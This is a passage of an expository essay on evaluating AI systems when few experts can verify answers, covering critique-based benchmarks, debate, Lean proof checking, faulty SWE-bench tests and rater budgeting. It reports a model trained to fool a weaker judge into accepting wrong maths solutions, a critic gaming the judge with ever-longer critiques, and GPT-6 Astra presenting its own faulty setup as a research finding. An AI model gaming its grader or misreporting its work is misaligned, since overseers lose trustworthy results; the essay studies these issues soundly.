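Marro and colleagues go further and propose a benchmark for questions whose answers people can't fully verify. An answer counts as correct if no AI critic can point to a specific error that stands up to checking. The procedure has four steps:

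1. An AI model writes a question and answers it. All the other models look for faults, and a single confirmed fault removes the question.
2. A second model answers the question. The author either accepts the answer or alleges a specific problem, such as a counterexample or an unexplained step.
3. The two models may debate the allegation. Models outside the dispute then vote on it.
4. If the vote isn't unanimous, people decide whether that one allegation is right.

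A person who could not follow a 50-page proof may still be able to tell whether one line follows from the line before.

Marro and colleagues tried this in mathematics with eight models, which wrote 352 questions and gave 2,464 answers to one another's questions. People with master's degrees or doctorates spent about 90 hours on the disputes, which averages roughly two minutes for each of the 2,464 answers. They could use any tools, including AI models, and skip questions outside their competence.

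To rank the models without knowing how hard each question was, they estimated a strength *b* for each model and a difficulty *d* for each question from the results. The chance that an answer survives is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*b* − *d*)),

which is 50% when strength equals difficulty and 73% when strength is one unit higher. The resulting order had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' results in mathematics competitions. That is a fairly easy test, because the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and almost any sensible exam would separate those. It is more striking that the rankings barely changed when weak models, including GPT-3.5, replaced the human adjudicators.

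An answer that survives critique may still be wrong. If 80% of answers are right and critics expose 70% of the wrong ones, 93% of the survivors are right. If critics expose only 20% of the wrong ones, the figure is 83%, hardly better than the 80% without critics. Marro and colleagues had a stronger model compare surviving answers to the same question. The answers contradicted each other in 160 of 3,779 pairs, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. This check can't detect a mistake that both answers share.

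The method also depends on errors being easy to confirm from a short excerpt. Many errors in mathematics are, and no one has to judge a proof that a computer can check in full. Fewer errors in Palmyrene translation can be confirmed this way. If a critic claims that a translation misreads a word, someone who can't read Palmyrene could confirm it only with a dictionary that covers that use of the word.

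### Persuasive wrong arguments

Judges can also accept a bad argument because it is persuasive. In a 2024 fact-checking experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues, AI explanations helped people work faster but also led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing.

The danger grows when developers train AI systems to persuade a judge. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solutions to mathematics problems. The model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic largely prevented this and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when a program checked the model's answers against the correct ones.

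But the critic then learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, until Kenton and colleagues limited each critique to 150 words. They think this kind of exploitation probably happens by default. Evaluators who use ready-made models only for labelling don't train them against the judge, so they face a milder version of the problem.

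Honest critics also face arguments they can't refute in time. If a long argument has one false step and neither side can find it, the critic can only say that something must be wrong somewhere. Theorists call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) reply with a rule that lets the critic win by showing that an argument is fragile. Suppose an AI system claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion, and reports that 66 do. If the majority claim is false, at most 49 do, so the system misreported at least 17 of the 66. A random sample of 10 of the 66 would then include a misreported paper at least 96% of the time. If the system reports only 50 supporting papers, the argument is fragile because one false report could decide the matter, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it.

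Li and colleagues prove that honesty is then the best strategy for both sides. They define the judge's verdict on each small claim as correct, but a non-expert's verdict may be wrong.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for human mistakes. A person accepts a claim only after it passes enough small checks. If a false claim has a 50% chance of passing each check and a true one has a 98% chance, five checks let through 3% of false claims and 90% of true ones. Ten checks let through 0.1% of false claims and 82% of true ones, so more checking also rejects more true claims.

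The method requires knowing how likely each check is to expose a false claim, however the AI system answers. Choosing checks at random gives a known probability, but it can be very small. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that may contain a conflict. If only one of 100 requirements is broken, finding it with 95% probability takes about 300 random checks, so checking all 100 would be quicker. Their experiments included no human participants, so the human error rates are still assumptions.

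### Biases that judges and debaters share

Adding judges does little to correct a mistake that most of them start with. In Carro and colleagues' three-person groups, the confidence-weighted vote after the debate was right only 44% of the time when at least two members began with a false belief about the topic. Expanding panels of AI judges from three members to seven brought no reliable gain.

Discussion could make this worse. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges who alone had the right answer gave it up more often than judges who alone had the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in those with seven members. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so the choice of models may not fully explain the difference.

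The debaters can also share a mistake. If two AI systems had debated the human chromosome number using textbooks from 1950, a sensible judge would have chosen 48 instead of 46. Sandwiching would not have revealed the error, because the experts checking the result would also have answered 48.

### Questions beyond the experts

Sandwiching measures accuracy on questions that experts can answer, but the evaluator may most want help with questions that experts can't answer. Suppose assisted non-experts are right on 90% of the items that experts can check, and no expert can check 200 of the 1,000 items. Overall accuracy could then be from 72% to 92%, depending on how many of those 200 the non-experts get right.

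Accuracy may well be lower on those items. A critic that is better than the judge on ordinary questions may be no better on the hardest ones, and nobody can measure the difference without trusted labels. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared debate with other forms of oversight in a set of games and found that every method failed more often as the supervised system grew stronger.

An evaluator can look for such a decline by sorting the items that experts can still check by how long the experts needed. If assisted accuracy is 95% on items that take five minutes and 75% on items that take a day, 90% is too optimistic an estimate for items the experts cannot check. Specialists from neighbouring fields can also act as the non-experts, with the few real experts checking their labels. This brings the test closer to the limit of what anyone knows, but it takes more of the real experts'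 time.

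## Evidence that does not rest on an expert's opinion

When an item is too hard for the available experts, more of their opinions may not help, but an evaluator can sometimes use other evidence. A computer can check a proof, and a test or measurement can show whether something works. The evaluator can also build a question around a known answer, or wait for a later event to settle the question. Each approach still needs experts, but often for a smaller job, such as reading what a theorem states instead of checking its whole proof.

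### How a proof checker works

*Lean* is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check it. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. Taylor uses it mainly because its library, Mathlib, contains a large body of checked mathematics.

A mathematician or an AI system states a theorem and then writes a proof. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows the rules of logic. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that the kernel is the only part people have to trust, because it should reject an invalid proof no matter which tool produced it.

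To prove that *n* + 2 is even whenever *n* is even, an author can write *n* = 2*k* and name *k* + 1 as the number whose double is *n* + 2. The kernel then confirms that 2(*k* + 1) = 2*k* + 2. If the author got a sign wrong and wrote *k* − 1, the two sides would not match and the kernel would reject the proof. A human referee could easily miss the same error on page 140 of a paper.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, covering 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error of this sort had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

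About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). This alone is weak evidence that the checked papers are safer, because all three withdrawals came from one mistake, which would probably have fallen among the 55% without code anyway. The better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

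### What an expert still has to read

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which rules out positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Someone could write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false although the theorem is true. If an evaluation asked AI systems to prove or disprove the formal statement, a system could disprove it in one line. Lean would correctly accept the disproof, and the answer key would record that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

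A formal statement can also be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* shows a theorem named "primes are odd", which is meant to state that every prime greater than 2 is odd but has an extra assumption that the prime equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the kernel accepts the proof even though the theorem applies to no primes.

Empty or weakened statements are more dangerous for an answer key than false ones, because they make the proof easier without alerting anyone to the error. Honest attempts to prove a false statement fail, which gives someone a reason to recheck it.

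The Lean code may also cover only part of a paper. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share of OpenAI's results with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, and noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so an evaluator would be wrong to record the whole paper as "checked in Lean". OpenAI had not claimed that the code stated the paper's main theorem.

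How much expert time a checked proof saves depends on how long the statement is:

- **Nine lines:** One of OpenAI's papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement has nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function.
- **Twelve statements:** For an earlier OpenAI release of ten results, a reader could check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.
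- **More than 10,000 lines:** A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs this much code on top of Mathlib, because the library lacks some of the definitions.

When a statement is too long to read comfortably, the existence of a proof is some evidence that the statement is right. The AI company Axiom has produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. Xena argues that the strongest evidence for the definitions is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem with them. If a faulty definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But if the statement is only that every finite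 simple group is on the list, it would still be true with a definition that let in too much, so the proof would not rule out that mistake.

Someone also has to run the check. Rute (2025) mentions three faults to look for in a submitted proof: the code does not run, the author has changed the theorem's statement, or the proof rests on extra assumptions. Checking for these takes no knowledge of the subject, but it can take a large computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he could run the code only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The kernel can also have bugs, and Lean's developers published an account of one in August 2026. Running the proof through a second, independently written kernel reduces that risk.

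An evaluation can use the checker as its grader. Lean's leaderboard for AI systems accepts any solution that is correct and passes automatic tests, however unreadable the code. An expert has to approve each formal statement once, and the computer can then grade every later attempt. This works only for questions that someone can state formally, which excludes translations from Palmyrene and most of medicine.

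### When a program's tests are wrong

Computer programs rarely come with proofs, so evaluators usually run tests on them. *SWE-bench Verified* is a set of 500 problems reported by users of real Python projects. An AI system sees the report and the code, and tries to fix the problem without seeing the tests. It passes if its version of the program passes every test.

The projects' own developers wrote the tests to go with one particular fix. Three software developers independently reviewed each problem to check whether the tests were fair to other fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems still had errors.

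In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a closer look at 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI chose those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. A further team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

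| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | The tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | The tests cover three separate problems, but the description covers only one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

OpenAI chose to audit problems that a good model kept failing, so the 59.4% fault rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. As with the difficulty filter in Humanity's Last Exam, that selection concentrates the faulty items. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty. That is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate, even though three people had approved each of the faulty problems.

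A system that fixed every problem but could not guess the unstated requirements would therefore score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for genuine improvement. Some systems also had information about requirements that the descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned an option that the tests required, which it had memorized from the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

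Tests can also accept wrong programs. If a test gives a sorting program the list 3, 1, 2 and expects 1, 2, 3, a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. OpenAI's audit was unlikely to find tests like this because it covered problems that the model often failed. An expert can check for both kinds of fault by writing two or three correct solutions that work differently and a few plausible wrong ones, then seeing which the tests accept.

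### Measurements

A laboratory measurement can settle a question that experts only have opinions about, but someone has to judge whether the method is good enough. The biologists who wrongly reported 48 human chromosomes had counted them, and more counting with the same method probably would not have corrected the error.

A measurement is therefore most useful when it supplies evidence the earlier raters lacked, as the special stain did in the study of brain tumours. The person who reads the measurement should not know the proposed label, because people tend to doubt results they did not expect.

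### Building a question from its answer

An evaluator can sometimes choose the answer first and derive the question from it. For example, the evaluator can pick the solutions 2, 5 and −3, multiply out (*x* − 2)(*x* − 5)(*x* + 3), and ask for the solutions of *x*³ − 4*x*² − 11*x* + 30 = 0. The evaluator knows the answer without having solved the equation, and can make thousands of such questions with a short program.

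The same idea works outside mathematics. An evaluator could take a well-preserved Palmyrene inscription, hide a few letters and ask an AI system to restore them. No expert needs to judge the restoration, because the hidden letters are the answer. But the transcription still comes from an expert. A different restoration might also make sense but be scored as wrong, so an expert would have to decide which gaps allow only one reading.

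Questions made this way may also be easier than real ones. On a real stone, letters tend to disappear where the surface is worn, so the letters next to a gap are often also hard to read. If the evaluator hides letters at random in a clear text, the system has better clues than an epigrapher would.

Planting a known error raises the same problem. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can recognise badly designed machine-learning experiments. In one trial, the researchers took 100 research proposals that reviewers had considered sound and replaced the datasets and measures of success with ones from an unrelated field. GPT-5.4 approved 77 of the originals but only one of the altered versions. Yet it also approved about 35% of the real proposals that reviewers had scored as unsound. An evaluator who relied on the planted errors would have concluded that the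 model caught 99% of bad designs, but it caught about 65% of those the reviewers had identified.

The gap matters when an evaluator uses planted errors to estimate how many real ones an audit has missed. Suppose the evaluator secretly adds 20 wrong answers to a key. An auditor finds 16 of them (80%) and 24 wrong answers that were already there. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the key originally had 24 / 0.8 = 30 wrong answers, and the auditor missed six of them. If the auditor finds only 40% of real errors, it had 60, and the auditor missed 36.

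Planted errors should therefore be based on mistakes people have made, such as those in published corrections or earlier audits. The evaluator can also compare how often the auditor finds each kind of error on a small set where both the planted and the natural errors are known. Ho and colleagues plan to try subtler flaws, such as a missing comparison or test data that leaks into training.

### Waiting for the outcome

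If the label is a forecast, the evaluator can wait and check it against what happens. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this to judgements of research. They gave AI models without internet access a fixed collection of evidence from before a cutoff date and asked about later events. In one task, a model saw four papers from the same conference and year and picked the one it expected to receive the most citations. In another, it predicted whether a paper would win an award.

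Waiting for outcomes keeps the answers out of a model's training data, which is an advantage over an old answer key. Most models had a cutoff of January 2025, and Ye and colleagues collected the outcomes that November. As evidence of this advantage, they cite the awards task, where scores differed between papers from before and after the cutoff. That evidence is mixed, because models that remembered past awards should have done better on the older papers, but seven of the 11 did better on the newer ones.

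The outcome is also only a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the evaluator wants to know. Counting citations doesn't require an expert, but someone has to judge whether the count reflects the quality of the idea. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that visibility and the habits of a research community affect citations, and they report no comparison with expert judgements. Choosing four papers from one conference removes the effect of the conference's reputation, but not the effect of famous authors or a fashionable topic.

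Researchers also cite a paper because they use its dataset, need a standard reference or want to criticise its result. Even an unreliable paper can gather many citations. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes a May 2025 study that other papers had cited hundreds of times before its publisher retracted it over unreliable findings.

Some evaluators compare papers of different ages by *citation velocity*, the number of new citations per month. A paper with 60 citations after 15 months has a velocity of 4, and one with 40 after five months has a velocity of 8. This measure favours methods that others can adopt at once. A difficult result that takes researchers three years to absorb would score badly, and the short period in Proof of Time has the same drawback.

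Citation counts are least reliable in the fields that most need a substitute for experts. If only five people study a subject, even an excellent paper may get only a few citations. If two papers shared eight citations, and each citation was equally likely to go to either paper, the split would still be five to three or more uneven 73% of the time.

### Reusing reviewers' scores

SoundnessBench takes its main labels from judgements that experts had already made for another purpose. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviewers' scores, including one for soundness. Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 submissions and kept those whose reviewers were fairly confident and largely agreed. They labelled a paper high if its average soundness score was at least 3 and low if it was at most 2, and dropped papers in between. An AI model then extracted the hypothesis and the experimental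 plan from each paper, leaving out the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, 641 labelled high and 458 low.

The reviewers had seen complete papers, so good results may have made a weak design look better. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, one researcher per proposal. The accuracy figures that Ho and colleagues report for AI models against both sets of labels imply these counts:

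| | Researcher: sound | Researcher: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: high | 69 | 50 |
| Reviewers: low | 17 | 191 |

The two labels agree on 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80%, with a kappa of 0.53. Researchers agreed with 92% of the low labels but only 58% of the high ones. Low labels are more common in this sample than in the full benchmark, so at the same rates, agreement across all 1,099 proposals would be about 72%, even after Ho and colleagues removed the borderline cases.

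The reviewers alone approved 50 proposals, possibly because good results swayed them, the extracted plans lost details that made the designs sound, or the researchers were stricter. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so nobody can tell how often a second would have agreed. Reusing reviewers' scores saves expert time, which TASTE could not do because it had to collect new preferences. But the reviewers' and researchers' labels are both opinions from the same field, so reusing scores does not protect against a mistake that most of the field makes.

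The proxy was still good enough to support the conclusion that the AI models are too lenient. On the same 327 proposals, the 12 models approved an average of 65.3% of those the reviewers' labels marked as unsound and 64.8% of those the researchers' labels marked as unsound. A high label is much less reliable for deciding whether to fund a particular proposal, since researchers who saw only the plan rejected 42% of the proposals that had one.

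## Spending limited expert hours and reporting what remains uncertain

Proofs, tests and later outcomes settle some items, but many still need an expert's judgement, so the evaluator has to decide how to use the hours available. If three experts have 60 hours between them to judge an AI system's answers, and each rating takes 20 minutes, they can produce 180 ratings.

The table compares four ways to use the limited expert hours. It assumes that the system is right on 70% of questions, and that each expert judges 90% of answers correctly and errs independently. Two experts therefore agree on 82% of answers.

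| Plan | Answers covered | Standard error of the score | 95% interval for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 answers once | 180 | 3.5 points | none |
| 90 answers twice | 90 | 4.5 | 73% to 89% |
| 60 answers three times | 60 | 5.2 | 70% to 90% for each pair |
| 120 answers once, 30 twice | 150 | 3.8 | 65% to 92% |

Rating 180 answers once each gives the most precise score, but the expected score is 66% instead of 70%, because the experts reject more right answers than they accept wrong ones. The evaluator couldn't detect this from the ratings. If the evaluator divides the answers among the experts at random, a large difference in strictness between experts might show, but with 60 answers each, the gap between two experts' acceptance rates has a standard error of about 9 points.

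Rating 90 answers twice shows which labels are in doubt, but the evaluator can expect about 16 disagreements and will have no expert hours left to settle them. Rating 60 answers three times allows a majority vote, which is right on 97% of answers, and lets the evaluator estimate each expert's accuracy. But it covers only a third as many answers as rating each one once.

The mixed plan is a good default for a single average score. It is nearly as precise as rating everything once, and the 30 shared answers give a rough figure for agreement if the evaluator picks them at random. For an answer key that will be used to test many systems, more ratings per item are worth the extra expert time, because every wrong label will affect the score of every future system. No plan reveals a mistake that all three experts share. If there is only one expert, a second rating measures only that expert's self-consistency.

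### More items or more raters

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied the same choice for much larger groups of raters. Google Research published recommendations from the work in Korn and Welty's *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026). The study used a simulator that works as follows:

1. For each item, it draws a division of opinion, such as 70% of people calling a comment toxic. A real dataset determines which divisions are likely.
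2. It draws a number of human ratings from that division, and the same number of responses from model A.
3. It draws model B's responses after mixing in random noise, so B is worse by design.
4. It scores both models against the human ratings. After 1,000 repetitions, it compares the results with those for two equally good models.

The data covered the toxicity of social media comments, the safety of chatbot conversations (the DICES dataset), offensive language as judged by people in 21 countries (D3code), and tweets about jobs. Pandita and colleagues varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500.

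The best balance depended on the metric. *Accuracy* compares a model's most common response with the most common human rating, while *total variation* compares the full split of opinion. If 60% of people and 90% of a model's responses say "toxic", the split differs by 0.3 for "toxic" and 0.3 for "not toxic", or 0.6 in total. The table shows the smallest number of ratings that reliably separated the models when B's responses contained 30% noise, and the best number of raters per item for that many ratings.

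| Dataset | Ratings, accuracy | Raters per item | Ratings, total variation | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, changes of job | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Korn and Welty advise adding items if the metric is accuracy and adding raters per item if the metric reflects the range of opinion. They write that evaluators often need more than ten raters per item instead of the usual one to five, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the balance between items and raters suits the metric.

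The larger numbers of raters per item need some caution. With 1,000 ratings and 120 raters per item, the toxicity test would have eight comments, and a test with 250 ratings at 240 per item would have one tweet. Tests this short can separate two simulated models when one has the same share of noise on every item, but a real test this short would leave out most of what it is meant to cover. The simulator also draws more responses from each model as the number of raters rises, so part of the gain comes from sampling the models more. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval for total variation instead of the clearest significance test, the best number of raters per item was between one and eight. They have not checked the results on newly collected ratings because collecting them would have cost more than their laboratory could afford.

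### When only three experts exist

A field with three experts cannot supply ten raters, and asking each expert several times would not produce ten independent opinions, but the field may not need ten. In the toxicity data, a few raters represent a large public, so a small sample can easily give a wrong picture of how opinion divides. If three people are the whole field, their ratings already show the full range of expert opinion on an item, apart from accidental errors.

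The simulator also treats raters as interchangeable. An earlier study of the same question, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), describes the responses to each item as "effectively, an anonymous sample". This assumption is reasonable with thousands of raters, whose individual habits mostly cancel out, but with three experts the same habits recur on every item. If one expert misreads a rule, the mistake could affect a third of the labels in the 180-answer plan, and adding items would not reduce that share.

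The advice to prefer more items when measuring accuracy applies best here, since it matches the budget example. But accuracy in the simulator means matching the most common human rating, which may be wrong. An evaluator therefore can't use the study to determine how many experts it takes to get a factual label right.

### Saving hours before the rating starts

Experts waste time when they interpret an instruction differently and have to relabel the items it affects. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a workflow for avoiding this, which they developed while building AI models for legal and tax work at Thomson Reuters:

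1. Match experts to items by narrow specialty. A tax lawyer may be no help with securities law.
2. Check the draft guideline for common gaps before any expert uses it.
3. Have the experts independently rate a small pilot batch with many boundary cases, then discuss it and revise the guideline.
4. Have them rate the full set independently, calculate agreement, and send back only the disputed items.
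5. Let a neutral expert, chosen in advance, break any deadlock.

The check in step 2 uses a list from an earlier study by Jie Ruan and colleagues, who found at least one gap in 77% of the guidelines they examined. The list covers ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales, missing edge cases, assumptions about what raters already know, inflexible instructions, unconscious bias and ethical oversights, with an "other" category for anything else. An AI model can draft the guidelines and later search them for gaps, but Chen and colleagues want a person to revise the draft before that search because they don't trust a model alone to catch problems such as bias.

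A pilot for rating translations from Palmyrene might include one that reads "Regina, the freedwoman of Barates" and leaves out "alas". If the guideline doesn't say whether an omission counts as an error, the experts will discover this gap after a few ratings instead of after 180.

The pilot takes 11 of the 60 expert hours if three experts each rate eight boundary cases and then meet for an hour. The other 49 hours allow 147 ratings, enough to rate 80 answers once and another 30 twice, with seven ratings left for disputes. The standard error of the score rises from 3.8 points to 4.4. This loss of precision is worth accepting if the pilot prevents a misunderstanding that would have shifted the score by several points. The evaluator should leave the pilot items out of the agreement figure because they were chosen to be hard.

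The workflow comes from experience, and its description doesn't include figures for how much it raised agreement. Like adjudication, it would miss mistakes that the experts share. A very small field may also not have a neutral expert.

A short evidence packet can save more time. Someone without rare expertise, or an AI model, collects the passages relevant to an item so that the expert doesn't have to search for them. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of why AI search agents fail, did this for records that averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens (word fragments). Claude Opus 4.6 proposed a few places where the agent might have gone wrong, each with a reason and a suggested label. Human annotators checked every proposal and could change or discard it. The researchers chose a model that they would not later test against the labels.

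If packets cut each rating from 20 minutes to 12, the remaining 49 hours would yield 245 ratings instead of 147. But a packet may omit a passage that would have changed the expert's mind. Two experts who read the same incomplete packet may also make the same mistake, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. An evaluator can test for this by having one of the two experts on each shared item work from the full sources. Suggested labels can also be left out of the packet so that they don't sway the experts. *SearchAuditor* had only one annotator label each case, so it couldn't measure how often its suggestions swayed people.

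### When only the task's owner can grade

Sometimes only the person who asked for a piece of work can say whether it is acceptable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, faced this when it tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard in a later round.

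Although the average was 65%, Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the tasks if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Someone unfamiliar with the experiment could easily have accepted that conclusion.

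Any competent reader of the records could confirm that the limit is faulty. But Epoch decides whether a chart is too cluttered for its style, so an outside designer who liked the chart would not prove the grade wrong. An owner who grades alone should therefore separate the factual rubric items from those the owner decides, and have someone else check the factual ones. For the rest, the owner can write the rubric before seeing any output, grade the outputs mixed with employees' work without knowing who made each piece, and regrade a few pieces later. If work that the organisation accepted from employees also fails, the rubric is stricter than the real standard.

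The choice of tasks affects the score too. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. If a model scores 60% on each of five tasks and 100% on a sixth, dropping the sixth lowers its average from 67% to 60%. Evaluators who drop solved tasks should say so, or progress will look slower than it is.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Whoever sets the labels, some will be wrong. Let *a* be a system's accuracy on items with a correct key, *e* the share of items with a wrong key, and *m* the rate at which the system's answers match the wrong keys. Then

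observed score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *me*.

If *a* is 95%, *e* is 18% and *m* is 0, the score is 0.95 × 0.82, or 78%. The system fails on only 5% of the sound questions, but a reader might conclude from the score that it fails on 22% of the questions.

A system that always gives the right answer never matches a wrong key, so it would score 1 − *e*, here 82%, which is the test's *accuracy ceiling*. A system can score higher by matching wrong keys. With *e* at 18%, a system that scores 88% has matched at least a third of the wrong keys, since the sound items supply at most 82 points. It may have learned the same misconception as the question writers, seen the answer key in its training data, or learned to predict what a writer probably intended. In a multiple-choice test, it may also have guessed on questions whose options are all wrong. Further gains above the ceiling are therefore weak evidence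 of greater knowledge.

A score above the ceiling can also mean that the evaluator overestimated *e*. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers' pre-release audits are consistent with a ceiling anywhere from 79% to 89%. Agreement between experts is an even rougher guide to the ceiling. Validators agreed with about 74% of GPQA's original keys, but a model that scores 80% may be better at the questions than the validators.

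An evaluator can estimate *m* from an audit. If the audit finds 18 wrong keys and the system matched three of them, *m* is about 17%. The estimate matters because the same score can correspond to different accuracies. With *e* at 18%, a score of 78% implies 95% accuracy on the sound items if *m* is 0, but 89% if *m* is 30%.

If two systems match wrong keys equally often, label errors shrink the gap between them but don't change their order. With *e* at 18%, a 5-point gap becomes 4.1 points. The order can change when the worse system matches more of the wrong keys:

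| System | Accuracy on sound items | Matches with wrong keys | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% | 79% |
| B | 92% | 30% | 81% |

B is worse on the sound questions but scores higher. In general, the order reverses when B's rate of matching wrong keys exceeds A's by more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times A's lead on sound items. For a lead of 3 points:

| Share of wrong keys | Difference in *m* that reverses the order |
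|---|---|
| 5% | 57 points |
| 10% | 27 |
| 18% | 14 |
| 25% | 9 |

Reversals are therefore unlikely unless the key has many errors or the systems' scores are close. The repairs in *HLE-Verified* revealed no reversals. Reversals are more likely if one system's developer also helped to make or check the key.

With few expert labels, chance is often a bigger problem than errors in the labels. If two systems differ in correctness on 15% of 150 questions, the standard error of the gap between them is about 3 percentage points, so a true lead of 3 points could easily disappear or reverse in the results even if every label were correct.

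### What to report

Readers can judge a score only if they know how the evaluator made the labels. A report should state:

- **Who rated:** each rater's qualifications, and whether they trained together, wrote the questions or helped build the system
- **How many people saw each item:** and whether they had seen the key, a colleague's label or an AI model's suggestion
- **Agreement before and after discussion:** as counts, with intervals, and with the number of labels that changed
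- **Undecided items:** how many there are, why they remain open and how the score treats them

For the mixed plan, a report might state that three experts, two of whom had the same teacher, rated 150 answers. Of these, 120 were rated by one expert each, and the other 30, chosen at random, were rated by two. The two experts gave the same label to 25 of the 30 (83%, with an interval of 66% to 93%) before discussion and to 28 afterwards. Reporting only the 28 would make the experts' independent labels seem more consistent than they were, and reporting only that there were three experts would hide the fact that most answers had a single rater.

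Intervals matter most when the panel is small. In *PanicToCalm* (2025), a study of AI counselling for panic attacks, three experts chose the better response in each of 50 pairs. Their majority choice matched GPT-4o's in 88% of pairs. But agreement among the experts, measured by a statistic related to Gwet's AC1, was only 0.415, with an interval from 0.208 to 0.622. Reporting the 88% alone would make the experts' judgments look much more consistent than they were.

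Results for subgroups need the same care. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether AI assistants anticipate users' needs, compared a model judge with people on 45 items that each had at least three human ratings. The model and human ratings matched exactly on 29 items and were within one step on 42. Two of the three types of item had no more than 14 examples each, so the paper described the differences between types as "directional" and did not rank them. It also reported the median time per rating, about four minutes, which helps readers judge how closely people looked at each item.

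Publishing each expert's labels lets others recalculate the results, but in a field of five people, "Expert B" may be easy to identify. The evaluator should agree with the experts in advance on what to publish, since an expert who expects colleagues to read every label may avoid unpopular ones.

The reported score should reflect undecided items. Suppose the experts can't settle 12 of the 150 answers, and the system is right on 105 of the other 138. Its score is 76% if the 12 are left out, 70% if they all count as wrong, and 78% if they all count as right. Publishing the range shows how much the result depends on the undecided items, and listing them lets a future expert start there.
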